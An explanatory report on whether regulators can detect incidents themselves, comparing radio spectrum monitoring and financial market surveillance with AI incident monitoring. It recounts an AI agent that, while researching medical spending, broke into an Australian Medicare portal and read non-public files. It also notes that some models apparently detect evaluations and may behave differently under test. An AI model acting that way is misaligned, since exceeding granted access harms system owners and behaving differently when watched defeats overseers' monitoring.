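# Which Regulators Can Detect AI Incidents for Themselves

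## What does it take for a regulator to detect an incident itself?

Regulators are public authorities that hold companies and individuals to rules, such as who may transmit on a radio frequency, how traders may behave on an exchange, or how securely a firm must keep personal data. Before a regulator can enforce a rule, it has to learn that something has gone wrong. Its monitoring capacity is the ability of its own staff to find problems in data that they collect or receive continuously. A complaint-based regulator instead opens most of its cases after a complaint, a company report or a news story. This difference now matters for artificial intelligence (AI). When a chatbot or a piece of autonomous software misbehaves, the responsible authority may notice the problem itself or may hear about it from someone else.

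In 2026 Australian officials learned of a break-in at one of their own websites from the company whose software had done it, rather than from an alarm of their own. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States, the date some accounts use), an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as browsing or running code with little supervision, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The American developer OpenAI was running the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. On 10 September the team emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare,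 keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the email the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not know until nine days after OpenAI had sent it. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had not known about the break-in itself until August.

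### What counts as an incident

Writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm, directly or indirectly. They list four kinds of harm:

- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health;
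- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not. Perset and Aranda class near misses as "AI hazards", together with other circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. For a regulator trying to prevent harm, near misses may be more useful than incidents because they can reveal a dangerous fault before anyone gets hurt. Established high-risk industries collect them systematically. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The EU's AI Act mostly requires reports of harm that has already happened.

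The line between an incident and a near miss is not always clear. The agent in the Medicare portal read non-public files and wrote a small test file to a server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. This could be called either. How to count incidents can also be unclear. Perset and Aranda allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one, while Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether the same failure, repeated across many users, is one incident or many. A regulator that counts each case separately may never see one large enough to investigate.

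*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, starts the post-deployment period when a system enters at least partial working operation. By that test the Medicare agent was arguably not deployed, because OpenAI was still evaluating it, although the website it broke into was real. The OECD definition includes harm from development, but a supervisor that watched only products on the market would have had no reason to look at this agent.

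### Five ways of learning that something is wrong

An instrument is any device, program or standing data feed that a regulator uses to observe what it regulates. The first two routes below rely on instruments, and the rest depend on other people.

- The regulator measures for itself. National radio authorities, for example, search the band that satellites use to pick up distress beacons and locate unauthorised transmitters in it, under a programme of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency usually called the ITU.
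- Companies have to send it data continuously, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The nearest everyday example comes from a statistics body: the UK's Office for National Statistics receives a continuous feed of anonymised card payments, which Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, offer as a precedent for AI.
- A company has to report a particular event. Under the AI Act a provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, must notify an authority of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.
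- Someone complains. Australia's privacy regulator received more complaints about the federal government in 2023–24 than about all but one other sector, according to the Australian National Audit Office, or ANAO.
- Outsiders such as journalists or researchers find the problem and publish it. A BBC reporter asked an AI plush toy about how babies are made, and it answered with a self-harm crisis message, as Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, recounts.

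A compulsory data feed differs from a compulsory report in who has to notice the problem, though the two can look alike in a statute because both oblige a company to hand over information. With a feed, the regulator's analysts can find a pattern that the company has missed or would prefer not to mention. A report arrives only if the company has noticed the event, judged it reportable and submitted the report. The last step alone can take a long time. Auditors found that Services Australia had notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches over seven financial years, 117 of them 50 or more days after the agency knew of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

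A regulator that relies on public collections of AI incidents still depends on outsiders. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, for example, identifies cases from news outlets (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that such sources favour events with a human story or a measurable harm such as a death, so technical failures tend to be left out, and that entries can take days to months to appear.

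### Six questions for comparing regulators

The same six questions apply to regulators as different as a radio authority and a privacy commissioner. Can the regulator receive the signal? Does it know what normal looks like? Can it attribute the event? How long does detection take? How many of its alarms are false? Can it act on what it finds?

Whether a regulator can detect an incident itself depends partly on physics and partly on law. A radio transmitter cannot work without emitting energy that any suitable antenna in range will pick up, so the regulator needs no cooperation from the operator. A conversation with a chatbot usually travels encrypted between the user and the company, so a regulator cannot read it by intercepting the signal. The regulator needs a legal right to the company's records, or has to use the product and observe its answers.

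A regulator can do little with data unless it has a baseline to compare them with. A 2001 ITU recommendation describes monitoring systems that automatically compare measured transmissions with the licence database to reveal signals that have no matching licence. AI has no such register of permitted behaviour, and the number of reported incidents is a misleading substitute. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates three quantities that a raw count combines: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. Suppose monthly reports about a product rise from 100 to 200 while its use triples. Harm per use has fallen by a third if reporting habits have stayed the same, but it may have risen if users have grown tired of reporting. The count alone cannot distinguish these cases,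 so *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) treats incident reports as a noisy signal of the underlying risk, much as epidemiologists treat case reports.

Attribution means establishing which system, and which company or user, caused an event. This step failed for the toy in the BBC's test. The reporter had the toy and a record of its answers, but the BBC could not find out who made it, even after asking the website that sold it and people in the industry, and so had nobody to ask for an explanation. Attribution can be even harder for software, because a website's logs may show that an automated visitor did something without showing whose it was.

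Time to detection runs from the start of a problem to the moment the responsible authority knows of it. In the Medicare case it was 84 days if measured to when staff at Services Australia saw OpenAI's email, and about 92 if the responsible authority is the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Of the 84 days, up to 54 passed before OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in, another 29 before it wrote to the agency, and one more before anybody there read the message. A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened only the 29 days. During the first and longest period, OpenAI had nothing to report because it had not looked, and only better monitoring, by OpenAI or by someone else, would have shortened it.

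An authority can almost always detect more incidents, and detect them sooner, by lowering the threshold at which its software raises an alert. But this also produces more false alarms, and somebody has to check each alert to see whether it is a real incident. Sidhu and colleagues describe this burden inside AI companies, where human operators must sort large volumes of automated alerts, and expect that balancing detection against false alarms will get harder as the systems grow. A public authority with a smaller staff would face the same problem earlier.

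Finally, a finding has to lead to action. When national authorities report an unauthorised signal in the distress-beacon band, the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau asks the country where the transmitter is located to stop the emission. The Bureau cannot switch the transmitter off itself, because only the national authority has that power. An AI supervisor could be in a similar position if it could observe a system running in its country but had no authority over the foreign company operating it.

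Strength in one of these abilities does not make up for weakness in another. A regulator with excellent data but no means of attribution is hardly better placed than the BBC was with the toy.

### What a delay costs

For a fault that keeps causing harm until someone stops it, the cost of late detection follows from a simple product:

total harm = events per day × days undetected × harm per event

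Suppose a product has a fault that harms 50 users a day, and each loses $100. If the regulator notices after one day, the fault has caused 50 events and $5,000 in losses. After 84 days, the delay in the Medicare case, it has caused 4,200 events and $420,000 in losses. Detection within a week would have limited the total to 350 events, preventing more than nine tenths of the harm. This suggests that a regulator that now takes months to detect incidents could get most of the benefit without real-time surveillance.

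Assuming the constant rate underestimates the number of events if the product is gaining users. If the fault starts at 50 events a day and the rate doubles every four weeks, about 14,000 events occur in 84 days. Events also continue between detection and repair, at the highest rate reached so far.

The formula is of little use for a single, sudden harm. If an agent shuts down a hospital's computers in an afternoon, learning of it that evening helps with the recovery and perhaps with preventing a repeat, but the harm has already happened. To prevent that kind of event, a regulator has to notice the near misses that come before it.

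### Why AI systems are hard to observe

Unlike a transmitter, which is one object in one place, an AI model can run inside hundreds of products at once, under different names and with different instructions, and the company that trained it may not know what most of them are for. Stein and Dunlop distinguish four groups that each hold part of the information: the hosts that make a model available, the companies that build applications on it, the users of those applications, and the people affected by the results. Suppose a tool that ranks job applicants marks down those with certain surnames. A rejected applicant knows about the rejection but perhaps not that software played a part. The employer sees a ranking, the application's maker sees rankings from its own customers, and the model's host sees requests to summarise CVs, with no record of who got the job. Each of them could look carefully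 and find nothing wrong. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every potential sign of harm, so detection has to combine several parties' observations.

AI systems also change, so an inspector who tests a chatbot in March may be testing a different system from the one that harmed someone in February. In workshops that NIST held in 2025, participants told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before using them. Even without an update, a model can respond differently to the same request, so failing to reproduce a complaint does not refute it. Rao and colleagues also note that some models have been able to detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

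Full access to the data would not let a regulator detect every incident. Operators of AI services already have automated monitors that read telemetry, the data a running system records about its own operation. Yet in a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some harms leave no trace in the logs because they occur later and elsewhere, to a user or to someone who never used the product.

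The data that would help most are also often private. Chatbot logs can contain medical details or political opinions, and Stein and Dunlop warn that governments restrict political freedom when they scan them. They mention one possible compromise: monitoring use only by businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

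## How do spectrum authorities find a transmitter that breaks the rules?

A spectrum authority decides who may transmit on which frequency, from where and at what power, and it can use its own receivers to check whether transmitters comply. Germany's is the Bundesnetzagentur, a federal agency that also regulates energy networks and has a role under the AI Act; the United Kingdom's is Ofcom and Ireland's is ComReg. If any regulators can detect incidents for themselves, spectrum authorities should be among them.

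### From the scan to the visit

The ITU's *Automation and integration of spectrum monitoring systems with automated spectrum management* (2013) describes how an authority can join its receivers and licence records into one system. Fixed stations monitor the same area for long periods and are particularly suited to shortwave, where signals travel very far and the antennas need a lot of space. FM radio and mobile phones use higher frequencies that do not carry as far, so staff have to bring receivers to the area of interest, either in vehicles or as transportable stations for rooftops and open country. Staff can operate many of the stations remotely. An ITU list of monitoring stations includes a direction finder in Fife, Scotland, that Ofcom controls from Baldock in Hertfordshire, some 500 kilometres away.

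An operator starts a search by entering a range of frequencies and a period of time. The receivers sweep the range, and software compares the signals they pick up with the licence database. It then lists the frequencies on which somebody is transmitting without a licence. The software also checks whether licensed transmitters are sending a signal that is too wide, too strong or slightly off its frequency, or are on the air at hours or from a place that their licences do not cover. Each monitoring station keeps a copy of the licences for its own area, so the comparison continues even if the connection to headquarters fails.

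The software raises an alert when it finds a mismatch. The number of false alarms depends largely on the tolerances. If a receiver can measure a frequency only to within 100 hertz, a deviation of 50 hertz could be measurement error, and software that reported it would flood the operators with alerts. The ITU therefore wants the tolerances to match the accuracy of the measurements. Operators can also set an alarm for sudden changes, in one example at about 10 decibels above the current signal level, or ten times the power. A trained person still has to examine the results before they enter the central database.

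Receivers run this search for unknown violators in the background and pause it whenever a scheduled measurement is due, such as finding the direction of a signal that someone has complained about. Automation has drawbacks, since a fault can put an unstaffed station out of action for a long time, and an operator tuning by hand can sometimes catch a weak shortwave signal that automatic equipment misses.

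If an alert is confirmed, the stations take bearings on the signal and a vehicle with a direction-finding antenna drives towards it. A screen shows the crew the signal's direction relative to the front of the vehicle, and software maps the bearings taken from successive positions until they cross at the source. An officer can then visit the address. According to ComReg's *Spectrum Intelligence and Investigations publishes Key Statistics 2023 / 2024*, one search and seizure that year ended an unlicensed broadcast in the Cork area, and ComReg sent legal notices to three further addresses where it suspected unlicensed broadcasting.

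### Locating the source

A direction finder typically has several antennas a short distance apart. A radio wave reaches them at slightly different moments, and the equipment uses these differences to calculate the angle at which the wave arrived. That angle gives a line on the map, and the transmitter is somewhere along it. A second station elsewhere gives another line, and the transmitter is where the two cross. Engineers call this method angle of arrival.

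A small error in the angle causes a larger error in position the further away the transmitter is. The direction finder in Fife is accurate to better than half a degree if the signal is clear enough. An error of half a degree is about 870 metres to either side at a distance of 100 kilometres, and 4.4 kilometres at 500. That is accurate enough to choose a town to search but not a house, so the vehicle is still needed.

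The alternative, time difference of arrival, uses receivers that have closely synchronised clocks and may be many kilometres apart. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, a millionth of a second. If receiver A picks up a signal one microsecond before receiver B, the transmitter is 300 metres closer to A. Suppose A and B are 10 kilometres apart. A transmitter on the straight line between them would be 4,850 metres from A and 5,150 metres from B. But it could be off to one side, 10,000 metres from A and 10,300 metres from B, or at any other point with the same difference. These points form a curve called a hyperbola, so an authority cannot locate the transmitter with only two receivers.

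At least three receivers are necessary because the authority does not know when the signal left the transmitter. For each receiver,

time of arrival = time of transmission + distance ÷ speed of light

On a flat map, this leaves three unknowns, the time of transmission and the transmitter's two coordinates. Each receiver supplies one equation. Suppose B is 10 kilometres east of A, and a third receiver, C, is 10 kilometres north of A. B picks up the signal 10.2 microseconds after A, so the transmitter is about 3.06 kilometres farther from B than from A. C picks it up 5.7 microseconds after A, so the transmitter is about 1.71 kilometres farther from C than from A. Each difference places the transmitter somewhere on a curve, and the two curves cross at a single point, 3 kilometres east and 4 kilometres north of A. In less favourable layouts the curves can cross twice, and a fourth receiver or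 a bearing is needed to identify the right point.

The ITU also describes a hybrid method that needs only two stations. Both record when the signal arrives, and the difference between the two times places the transmitter on a curve. At least one station also measures the signal's angle, and the transmitter is where that bearing crosses the curve.

These methods work even if the source isn't in the licence database or isn't a radio. In August 2023 Ofcom reported that engineers had traced a village's broadband problems to one resident's old television.

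### Most cases still begin with a complaint

According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Jahresbericht Telekommunikation 2025*, people reported more than 3,100 cases of radio interference and electromagnetic incompatibility to the agency's measurement service in 2025. Over 60% came through an online portal, from consumers, organisations and companies. More than 2,100 directly affected consumers, for example through poor broadcast reception or disturbed Wi-Fi. Air traffic control and the emergency services can reach the measurement service at any hour, while the telephone line for everyone else is open only from Monday to Friday. The figures cover only reported cases, so they don't show how many other problems, if any, the service found with its own receivers.

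ComReg reports in its *Spectrum Intelligence & Investigations Annual Report 2021* (2022) that most of its interference work is in response to complaints. So even the regulators with the best instruments act mostly because someone has told them about a problem.

In Ireland, where the numbers are much smaller than in Germany, ComReg handled 62 complaints in 2021–22 and responded to 98% of them within its target of five working days. In 2023–24 it received 73 reports of interference, not counting 47 about equipment in one Wi-Fi band. It classed 16 of the 73 as urgent enough for the five-day target and met the target in all 16. Over half of the sources were mobile phone signal boosters, which people install to improve reception, and one was a malfunctioning cigarette machine. The five days run from the complaint, so they do not include how long the interference went on before anyone complained.

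How much interference a regulator hears about also depends on which companies report it. Over three years, the mobile operator Three reported 178 cases to ComReg, while its competitors Vodafone and eir reported 17 and 6. ComReg found that the interference Three reported often affected all three networks. It attributes the gap to Three's closer monitoring of its own network and suspects that the others underreport. In many of these cases, therefore, a company's equipment detected the problem first.

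Complaints have the advantage of pointing to places where something is probably wrong. Ofcom's *FM technical inspection statistics and policy directives* separates inspections of small radio stations by what prompted them. The five community stations that Ofcom selected routinely in 2025 all complied with their licences. Between the start of 2025 and 20 May 2026, Ofcom completed four inspections after complaints and found a breach in three of them. These numbers are far too small to give a reliable rate, but they suggest why an authority with limited staff would start with complaints.

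Staff numbers are hard to compare. Ofcom's *Number of RF spectrum enforcement officers* lists about 242 people in the regulator's Spectrum Group in 2023–24. The group also issues licences, and Ofcom does not publish how many of its members investigate interference.

The instruments matter most after a complaint arrives. A spectrum authority can measure the signal itself, and the person responsible cannot edit the result, whereas a privacy regulator usually has to ask the company what happened. Recordings help when a complaint comes late. In a 2024 tender, Ofcom asked for a shortwave monitoring system that would let staff review the previous 96 hours, with direction-finding information on a map. A complaint about a signal from two days earlier could then still lead to its source.

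An authority that traces interference to its source may not have the power to stop it. In 2021–22 ComReg received reports from the United Kingdom and Germany of interference to broadcasts there, and the sources turned out to be in Ireland. Receivers abroad could pick up the signals, but an Irish authority had to remove the illegal stations.

Authorities measure without waiting for a complaint when they know in advance where a failure would be serious. In 2025 the Bundesnetzagentur monitored radio use on site at several large events, including a National Football League game in Berlin. It also uses measurements to check what companies report. Mobile operators send it monthly data on their network growth, which its staff verify in selected regions and along selected roads and railways. Since July 2025 the agency has had a new method for measuring mobile coverage, using eight ordinary smartphones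 carried in a vehicle. Four test call quality and four test data rates on the four German networks. The scanners it used before mainly recorded signal strength, which is a poorer measure of the service customers get.

### Taking products from the shops

A regulator can also look for faults before a device disturbs anyone. Inspectors from the Bundesnetzagentur take products from German shops, check their markings and documents, and measure some of them. The agency's *Statistik Marktüberwachung 2025* (2026) reports results separately for radio products and for other electrical products, which must not emit too much radio noise.

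| Products in 2025 | Radio products | Other electrical products |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from shops | 1,082 | 1,049 |
| Measured | 243 | 224 |
| Found faulty in any way | 766 | 469 |
| Faulty documents or markings | 739 | 421 |
| Failed the measurement | 104 | 72 |

Some products failed both the document check and the measurements. Most faults were formal, such as a missing declaration that the product meets EU rules. Only 27 radio products had correct papers and failed on measurement alone, but 43% of the radio products that the agency measured failed. That rate may overstate the problem among products on sale, because inspectors may choose to measure products they already suspect, but it still shows how much a document check can miss. All three samples of a solar inverter with Wi-Fi put too much electrical noise on the mains, exceeding the limit by up to 37 decibels, or roughly 75 times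 the permitted voltage.

The agency took 707 measures as a result, of which 23 were sales bans and the rest were demands to correct the fault. It also searches online shops, and platforms deleted 1,266 suspicious offers covering more than five million devices. Some were smartwatches that supposedly measured blood sugar but only simulated the reading. The EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products had already listed some of these models, so here too the first warning came from outside the agency.

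### Towards continuous monitoring

The ITU's *Next generation spectrum monitoring* (2024) describes current practice as reactive and ad hoc, and proposes networks that find problems with less human intervention. The main reason is that new systems use many weak transmitters instead of a few strong ones, often at higher frequencies, and a distant monitoring station may not receive them at all. The ITU therefore recommends supplementing the large fixed stations with many small, cheap sensors and with mobile ones, such as sensors carried on public transport. Software would learn the usual pattern of signals in each place and flag departures from it, since the skills of experienced operators are hard to replicate.

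A network of sensors can produce more data than an authority can easily transmit or store. One sensor making a complete recording of a band 20 megahertz wide produces 800 megabits per second, or 360 gigabytes an hour. Summarising signal strength across the band once a second produces only 86 megabytes an hour, about one four-thousandth as much. Sensors can reduce the volume further by reporting only the frequency, width, strength and time of each signal above a threshold. But this discards signals below the threshold, and identifying an unknown signal often requires the complete recording. The ITU's approach is to process most data at the sensor and send full recordings to the centre only for signals that the software does not recognise.

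In 2022 the Irish agency ComReg announced that it was rolling out a network of fixed and mobile monitoring stations covering 9 kilohertz to 6 gigahertz. Its *Spectrum Intelligence and Investigations Year in Review 2024* calls the network essential to its enforcement and interference investigations.

### Which AI incidents could this equipment register?

Radio monitoring works because anyone in range can receive a transmission, licences define what is normal, and the authority owns its receivers. It therefore does not need the violator, or a company like Three, to make the measurement.

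The same equipment could detect an AI incident only if the incident changed a radio signal. For example, an AI agent that manages a mobile network might raise the power of several masts above the licensed limit, or the software steering a drone might switch its radio to a frequency reserved for aircraft. Receivers in range could pick up both changes, and direction finding could locate the masts or the drone. But the alert would look the same if a technician had entered the wrong setting, so the authority would need the operator's records to establish that an AI system was responsible.

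A radio receiver could not have detected the break-in at the Medicare portal, because it involved no unlicensed frequency or excessive power. A receiver also would not reveal that a chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice over a home Wi-Fi connection, since encryption hides the conversation.

Taking products from shops comes closer to what an AI supervisor would need, because an inspector who has the device can also test what it does. But the test has to cover the right behaviour. A smartwatch can meet every limit on radio emissions and still show its wearer a made-up blood sugar level. An AI plush toy could likewise pass an emissions test, and an inspector would have to ask it a question about babies to discover that it answers with a self-harm crisis message.

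## How do financial supervisors watch every order in a market?

Financial supervisors require the companies that handle orders to report them, because an order gives off no physical signal that a regulator could detect for itself. In the United States, the reports on shares and share options go into one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Its main users include the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit body that supervises about 3,200 brokerage firms under the SEC's oversight and also runs surveillance for the exchanges.

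### What a record contains and when it arrives

Brokers and exchanges report every time they receive an order, pass it on, change it, cancel it or carry it out, as the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains. The reports include the security, the price, the number of shares, whether the customer is buying or selling, and how long the order remains valid.

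Suppose an investor asks her broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker passes the order to a second firm, which buys 600 shares on one exchange and 400 on another. Each company gives the order its own number. Whenever the order changes hands, the sender and the recipient both report it, so software can match their numbers, connect the whole chain and give it a single identifier. If one company forgets to report, the other's report shows that something is missing. A group of trading firms has asked the SEC to drop some of these double reports to save money, and the agency has asked for comments on how much this would reduce accuracy.

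The system also has to link a customer's trades across brokers. Each broker converts the customer's social security number into a code, and an isolated part of the database converts that code into a second one. The same person should get the same final code at every broker, so analysts can follow her trading without knowing her name. This works less well for foreigners, who may have several codes because they gave different brokers different identity documents.

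The records do not arrive in real time. The deadlines, in New York time, are as follows:

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 8 a.m., one day after the trade | Companies submit their records |
| Noon, one day after | The operator tells them about errors |
| 8 a.m., two days after | Regulators can see the unprocessed data |
| 8 a.m., three days after | Companies submit corrections |
| 8 a.m., six days after | Regulators can see the corrected and linked data |

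Putting events in the right sequence also depends on the companies' clocks. A November 2026 SEC proposal would require most of these clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two clocks that meet this standard can differ by 100 milliseconds. A trading program can place and cancel an order in less time than that, so two firms' timestamps do not always show who acted first.

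Brokers on an exchange floor do not have to report what they call out to each other to the audit trail until at least July 2030. The trail also excludes all futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, because they have a different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

### From billions of records to a few referrals a day

In 2025 FINRA processed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It watched trading for 26 organisations that run 35 stock and options exchanges. People could read almost none of these records, so FINRA runs programs called patterns, each of which searches for signs of a particular kind of misconduct. In 2019 it had almost 200 patterns covering more than 300 scenarios, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Delivered 'Unprecedented' Processing Volume in 2018* (2019). FINRA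 spent $7.1 million updating its surveillance systems in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

One kind of misconduct regulators look for is spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares at a higher price. He first places orders to buy 50,000 shares slightly below the market price. Other traders take this for real demand and raise their own bids. He sells his 1,000 shares to them and cancels the 50,000 a second later. The SEC's older system for requesting data from brokers covers only completed trades, so it would show only an ordinary sale. The audit trail also contains the cancelled orders, and the customer code connects them to the sale even if he used two brokers.

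A pattern could flag customers who repeatedly place large orders on one side of the market, trade on the other side and then cancel the large orders, but it would also flag many innocent traders. Market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, cancel most of their orders because they constantly have to update their prices. An analyst therefore has to review each alert before FINRA opens an investigation, asks the firm for an explanation or refers the case to someone else.

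In 2025, FINRA referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. That is about seven per trading day, assuming 250 trading days a year, or one for every 128 billion market events. FINRA's headline figures also include 602 "remediated alerts", but not the number of alerts that analysts checked and dismissed, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate of false alarms.

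More data has not led to more referrals. FINRA's *Key Statistics* show that daily market events rose from 315.4 billion in 2020 to 716.0 billion in 2024, while referrals for market abuse fell from 1,781 to 1,369. There may have been less abuse to find, but much of the additional data is probably automated price updates unrelated to abuse. The SEC calculates that options quotes on a typical day grew from 8.8 billion in early 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

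The SEC also searches the data itself. In December 2022 it said the audit trail had helped its staff uncover a scheme in which an employee of a large asset manager allegedly told a retired trader about the manager's orders in advance. According to the SEC, the scheme began in 2016 and made the two about $47 million. The staff did not need a customer complaint to find it, but detection took years.

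Complaints remain important even here, and investors sent 11,908 directly to FINRA in 2024. If a broker talks a pensioner into buying shares that are far too risky for him, the order looks like any other, and only the pensioner or his family can say what the broker told him.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC proposed the audit trail after a crash it had struggled to explain. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, which had been falling all day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' prices shortly before.

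The SEC and the futures regulator published their joint explanation on 30 September, 147 days later. It focused on an investment firm that had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other traders had exchanged 10,000 contracts, it would try to sell about 900. If nervous traders passed contracts back and forth and the volume rose to 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600, although there were no more real buyers than before.

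The investigation took so long partly because no single record of the day existed. Each exchange and broker had its own data in its own format. According to the SEC, combining such sources was slow and prone to error, and some records had no common field for matching them.

The SEC proposed a consolidated record on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. The purposes it gave in *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010) included reconstructing market events and acting against offenders quickly enough to freeze their profits. The agency adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan to carry it out in 2016. The exchanges declared the system complete on 15 July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

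Even now, the audit trail would not include the sale of the 75,000 contracts, because they were futures. A complete record would not have guaranteed a full explanation of the crash either. In April 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing the same futures contract on the day of the crash, and he later pleaded guilty. The futures exchange already had the records of his orders when the September 2010 report came out, but the report did not mention him.

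### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's October 2013 settlement order, technicians had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. The new code reused a software switch that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003, and on the eighth server the switch still activated that function.

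The old function should have stopped once it had bought or sold the number of shares the customer wanted. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked this to another part of the program, and nobody had tested the old function afterwards. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the function began sending orders and did not stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Engineers looking for the fault removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then malfunctioned in the same way.

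Starting at about 8 a.m., an internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error in the old function. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

The audit trail did not exist yet, and it would have been too slow to stop the losses. Under today's deadlines, the companies would have had until 8 a.m. the next day to submit their records, 22 and a half hours after the 45-minute fault began. Regulators could have seen the data 24 hours after that. They could then have reconstructed all 4 million trades, but Knight lost an average of $10 million a minute during the fault. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the trading after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million.

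### Trading halts and off switches

Only someone who sees orders as they arrive can stop a fault this fast. Exchanges see them and can interrupt trading automatically. During the 2010 flash crash, the futures exchange in Chicago paused trading in the affected contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

American exchanges have since introduced price limits for individual shares. For most large companies, the limits are normally 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes, which gives people time to find out what is wrong. A separate rule normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 7%, and again if the fall reaches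 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Falls of 7% stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

The exchange can halt trading quickly because it does not need to know who moved the price or why. But a program that loses money without moving prices much will not trigger a halt. Many of the 154 stocks Knight traded did not move by 10%, the usual threshold in 2012.

The firm itself can act more precisely because it knows which program is sending the orders. Since 2011 American brokers have had to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and block those that exceed preset limits. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking this rule. EU law has been more explicit since 2018, requiring firms that trade with algorithms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. They must also monitor their trading in real time, with alerts that appear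 within five seconds of the event. Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, though. By the time Knight stopped the program, it had built up unwanted positions worth several billion dollars and still had to get rid of them.

In both systems, the regulator sets the requirement and checks afterwards whether the company met it, but the company's staff or the exchange must press the button.

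### Europe asks which algorithm made the trade

Investment firms in the EU must report each completed trade to their national authority by the end of the next working day. The report must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one responsible for carrying it out. Firms give an identity number for a person and a code for an algorithm, which must be unique to that algorithm and stay the same over time.

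Suppose a supervisor notices 300 strange trades by one bank in a single morning. If they all have the same algorithm code, she can ask the bank about that program without first finding out which of its traders or systems was involved. She can also compare the trades with what the algorithm did last month. But each firm assigns its own codes, so if two banks buy the same software, it has a different code at each, and a fault that affects both will look like two unrelated problems.

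EU supervisors automatically receive daily reports of completed trades, but not of orders. Exchanges must keep records of all orders, including cancelled ones, for five years and hand them over when an authority asks. An authority that relied only on the daily reports could miss the spoofer in the earlier example.

The EU fills part of this gap with suspicious-order reports. Exchanges and brokers must run systems to detect insider trading and manipulation, and must report any reasonable suspicion to the authority without delay, even if the order never led to a trade. An order normally passes through both a broker and an exchange, so if one misses the problem or fails to report it, the other may still do so. The authority can also check the order records to see whether a firm should have filed a report.

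### The fight over the audit trail

Many people oppose the American system because of its cost and the amount of information it gives the government. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. One reason is that the system received 154 trillion events in 2024, over ten times the number assumed in the plan. Building it had already cost more than $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*.

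The trading firm Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association, a trade group, went to court over who should pay for the audit trail. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the 2023 funding model. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that the main reason was the SEC's failure to properly justify letting exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reported that the court put its decision on hold to give the SEC time for an economic analysis.

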